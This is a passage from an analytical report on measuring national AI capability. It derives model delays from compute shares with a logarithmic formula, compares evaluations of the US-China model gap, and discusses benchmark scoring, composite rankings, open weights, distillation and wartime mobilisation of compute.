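In the scenario, China also begins gathering its compute into one national project in 2026. There is little public sign of this. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese frontier development as having spread by mid-2026 from one laboratory to several, including Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Alibaba. A secret project could exist alongside them, but it would not have absorbed their compute.

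### From shares to a delay

To turn shares into a delay, suppose that every country's compute grows by the same factor each year. The follower's delay is then the time since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now:

Delay in years = ln(leader's share ÷ follower's share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The shares in the next table are invented. In the first row, the leader's companies own 70 per cent of the world's compute and the follower's own 5 per cent. The second and third rows count compute by user. In the second, the follower rents another 5 per cent of the world's compute from the leader's companies, and in the third it rents the same amount from companies in other countries.

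| Leader's and follower's shares, % | Delay if compute grows 3.3 times a year | Delay if it grows 2.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 5 | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 65 and 10 | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 70 and 10 | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |

Counting chips by user instead of owner shortens the delay by about eight months at the faster growth rate, even though no chips move. Nearly all the change comes from the doubling of the follower's own small share, so it hardly matters whose chips the follower rents.

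The growth rate affects the estimated delay more than the attribution rule does. Europe 2031 puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year, and at that rate the same shares imply a much longer delay, because the leader passed the follower's present level longer ago. The formula should use the growth rate from the years the delay covers, not a forecast of slower future growth. At 1.25 times a year, the rate Europe 2031 expects by 2031, shares of 70 and 5 per cent would give a delay of nearly twelve years, which is too long because the leader's compute was growing much faster for most of that time.

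The calculation also rests on several assumptions that are at best roughly true:

- shares stay constant over the period;
- both countries have equally good methods and use their chips equally well;
- both devote the same fraction of their compute to their best project;
- rented chips are as useful as owned ones;
- more compute leads to better models without any delay.

At the faster growth rate, an error of a factor of two in any of these changes the delay by ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3 years, or about seven months. The follower falls that much further behind if its methods are half as efficient, and catches up by the same amount if it puts twice as large a fraction of its compute into its best project.

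The delay calculated from Dean's forecast shares for 2027 depends on the attribution rule. Attribution by owner gives shares of 87 and 8 per cent and a delay of 2.0 years, while attribution by user gives 76 and 13 per cent and a delay of 1.5 years.

Comparing individual projects gives yet another forecast. The AI Futures Project argues that AI strength depends on how much compute a single project has. In its scenario, China's national project has 10 per cent of the world's compute and the leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent, which implies a Chinese lag of four to seven months. Before any merger into a national project, it put DeepSeek at barely 1 per cent and the American leader at 10 to 15 per cent, which implies a lag of about two years.

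### How far behind Chinese models are

Direct tests of models suggest a much shorter Chinese lag than national compute shares do. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American models by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

US government evaluations have produced similar results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months.

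Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, then appeared to close the gap. It ranked third in the world on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months.

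By mid-September, newer models from four American companies had pushed K3 down to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). On 27 November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Apart from the July claims about K3, most assessments made in 2026 put the gap at three to nine months.

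Other sources express the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI had the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, compared with 0.4 per cent in February 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. These sources may measure the gap on different scales, so their figures can't be assumed to form a trend.

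### Why the measures disagree

Stanford HAI's percentage is especially hard to interpret. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The scores work like chess ratings. In March the leaders had 1,503 and 1,464 points. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so if Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the American lead would shrink from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent even though no model had changed. Under the standard chess formula, a lead of 39 points means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

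The choice of tests matters even more. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI committed to its own set of tests in advance, including two whose questions are not public. The table shows some of CAISI's results as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| University maths contest for school pupils (PUMaC) | 96 | 96 |
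| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 90 |
| Rewriting software in another language, non-public | 78 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles, semi-private | 79 | 46 |

Both models solve nearly all the maths problems, so that test can no longer show which is better. Public tests can also leak into training data, which raises scores without improving skill.

CAISI combines its tests with a method designed for school exams:

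Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − task's difficulty))

The estimates of each model's ability and each task's difficulty are the ones that best fit all the results. Hard tasks, which only the strongest models solve, therefore affect the gap between the top models more than they would in a simple average of scores. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

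Converting scores into months of delay causes further disagreement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods: measuring from the earlier frontier model that scored just above the follower, measuring from the one that scored just below it, or comparing smooth trend lines. In Epoch AI's scores for 2025, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba scored 145.3 in July, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April (146.8). Its delay at release was therefore three months by the first method and four by the second.

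The leading Chinese models of that autumn scored no higher, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the 8.7-point gap at the end of 2025 equaled about seven and a half months of progress. Both estimates of the lag are correct, because the shorter one measures it on the day of a Chinese release and the longer one includes the wait for the next release. Each score also has a margin of error of about three points, or nearly three months of progress.

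The rule for assigning models to countries has only a small effect on the American lead over China. If an analyst credits Gemini 3 Pro to Britain, the best American score in Epoch AI's 2025 data drops to GPT-5.2's 152.0, and the lead shrinks by less than two months.

The gap also varies by skill, so a single number averages over real differences. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four in cybersecurity, where it matched a model from February. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tests, a few days after the model's high general ranking had made headlines.

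The test results differ more from the compute shares than from each other. By the delay formula, a seven-month gap means the leader's best project has about twice the follower's effective compute, but national compute shares of 70 and 5 per cent give a ratio of fourteen to one. Something else must account for the remaining factor of seven. Possible explanations include rented chips, better use of scarce hardware, borrowed methods, and American compute that goes to advertising and customers instead of research, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

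### Composite rankings

Some organisations avoid the chain by combining many indicators into one score. They usually put each indicator on a common scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Stanford's Global Vibrancy Tool, for example, combines indicators of research, investment, policy and other areas for each country, and lets users change the weights. The weights are value judgements, and they also determine which attribution rule has the most influence on the score.

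The example below is not Stanford's calculation. It uses three indicators that follow different rules, with the leading country set to 100 on each.

| Indicator | Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2024 | office of first grant | 16 | 100 |
| Notable models, 2025 | developer's country | 100 | 60 |
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | location | 100 | 14 |
| Score with equal weights | mixed | 72 | 58 |
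| Score with half the weight on patents | mixed | 58 | 68 |

The United States ranks first with equal weights, and China ranks first if patents get half the weight. Neither total can be used to answer any of the questions about which country's capability a system is, because each combines patents counted by patent office, models counted by company and compute counted by the location of the data centre. For example, an American company's data centre in Finland raises Finland's score for compute, while the model it trains there raises the American score for models.

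In their comparison of national AI policies, Prabhakar and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping compute, talent and economic conditions out of their policy score. They also decline to combine estimates of the AI workforce into one ranking, because the sources define AI jobs differently. This makes their results harder to summarise, but readers can see which facts support each judgement.

Like a simple count, a composite can still show changes over time if its rules and weights stay fixed. It is also worth recalculating the ranking with other reasonable weights. If the leader changes, as it does in the example, the ranking mostly reflects the priorities of whoever chose the weights.

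### What breaks the chain

A country can use a strong model with published weights even if it lacks the compute to train one. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models with published weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones. By the delay formula, a country with 0.1 per cent of the world's compute is five and a half years behind a leader with 70 per cent. If that country has enough chips to run a downloaded model, it can use one that is about four months behind the best closed models, even though any model it could build itself would be years behind.

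The delay in published models has also been falling. The British institute estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

Methods also spread between countries. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed other labs how further training could produce strong reasoning, so American companies could learn from Chinese work. ABC News reports that the United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation" of American models. If that is right, some of a Chinese model's capability came from American compute that isn't counted as China's in any national total. Researchers who change countries also take methods with them, including unpublished knowledge of failed experiments.

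In each of these cases, the follower does better than its compute share suggests. Unsuitable hardware has the opposite effect. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's report on the two chipmakers. A total in H100-equivalents would still count those Huawei chips in full.

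Rented compute helps only while the owner and its government allow it. In the sensitivity test, losing the rented chips would lengthen the follower's delay from 1.6 years to 2.2. This would not happen immediately, because the follower would keep the models it had already trained and only later ones would be affected. A forecast that assigns compute to its users therefore also needs an estimate of how much of each country's compute others could withdraw.

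### The case for national totals

One reply to these objections is that they apply to peacetime. In a crisis, a government could order companies to merge their projects, stop publishing weights and hand over chips now used to recommend videos. National AI power would then depend less on what each lab had before the crisis than on what the state could gather.

This argument has some force, because governments have plenty of compute to redirect. Dean estimated that China devoted only 20 per cent of its AI compute to developing advanced general models in late 2024, and forecast that this share would rise to 90 per cent in 2027. Under the delay formula, that increase alone would bring China forward by about fifteen months if the United States did nothing.

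If the United States redirected its compute in the same way, the advantage would cancel out and the delay would again depend on national totals. Comparing countries therefore makes more sense than comparing labs when both sides fully mobilise.

Closed borders would leave a government with the chips on its own territory, as in the Plover example, if its engineers could get them to work. The relevant total would therefore be those chips, not the owner's or the user's share as statisticians now publish them. Redirecting the chips would take time, since a data centre built to serve advertisements may lack the fast connections that training needs.

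In a long crisis, the supply of new chips would matter more than the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But both countries depend on factories in Taiwan, so a war there could stop much of the growth that the delay formula assumes.
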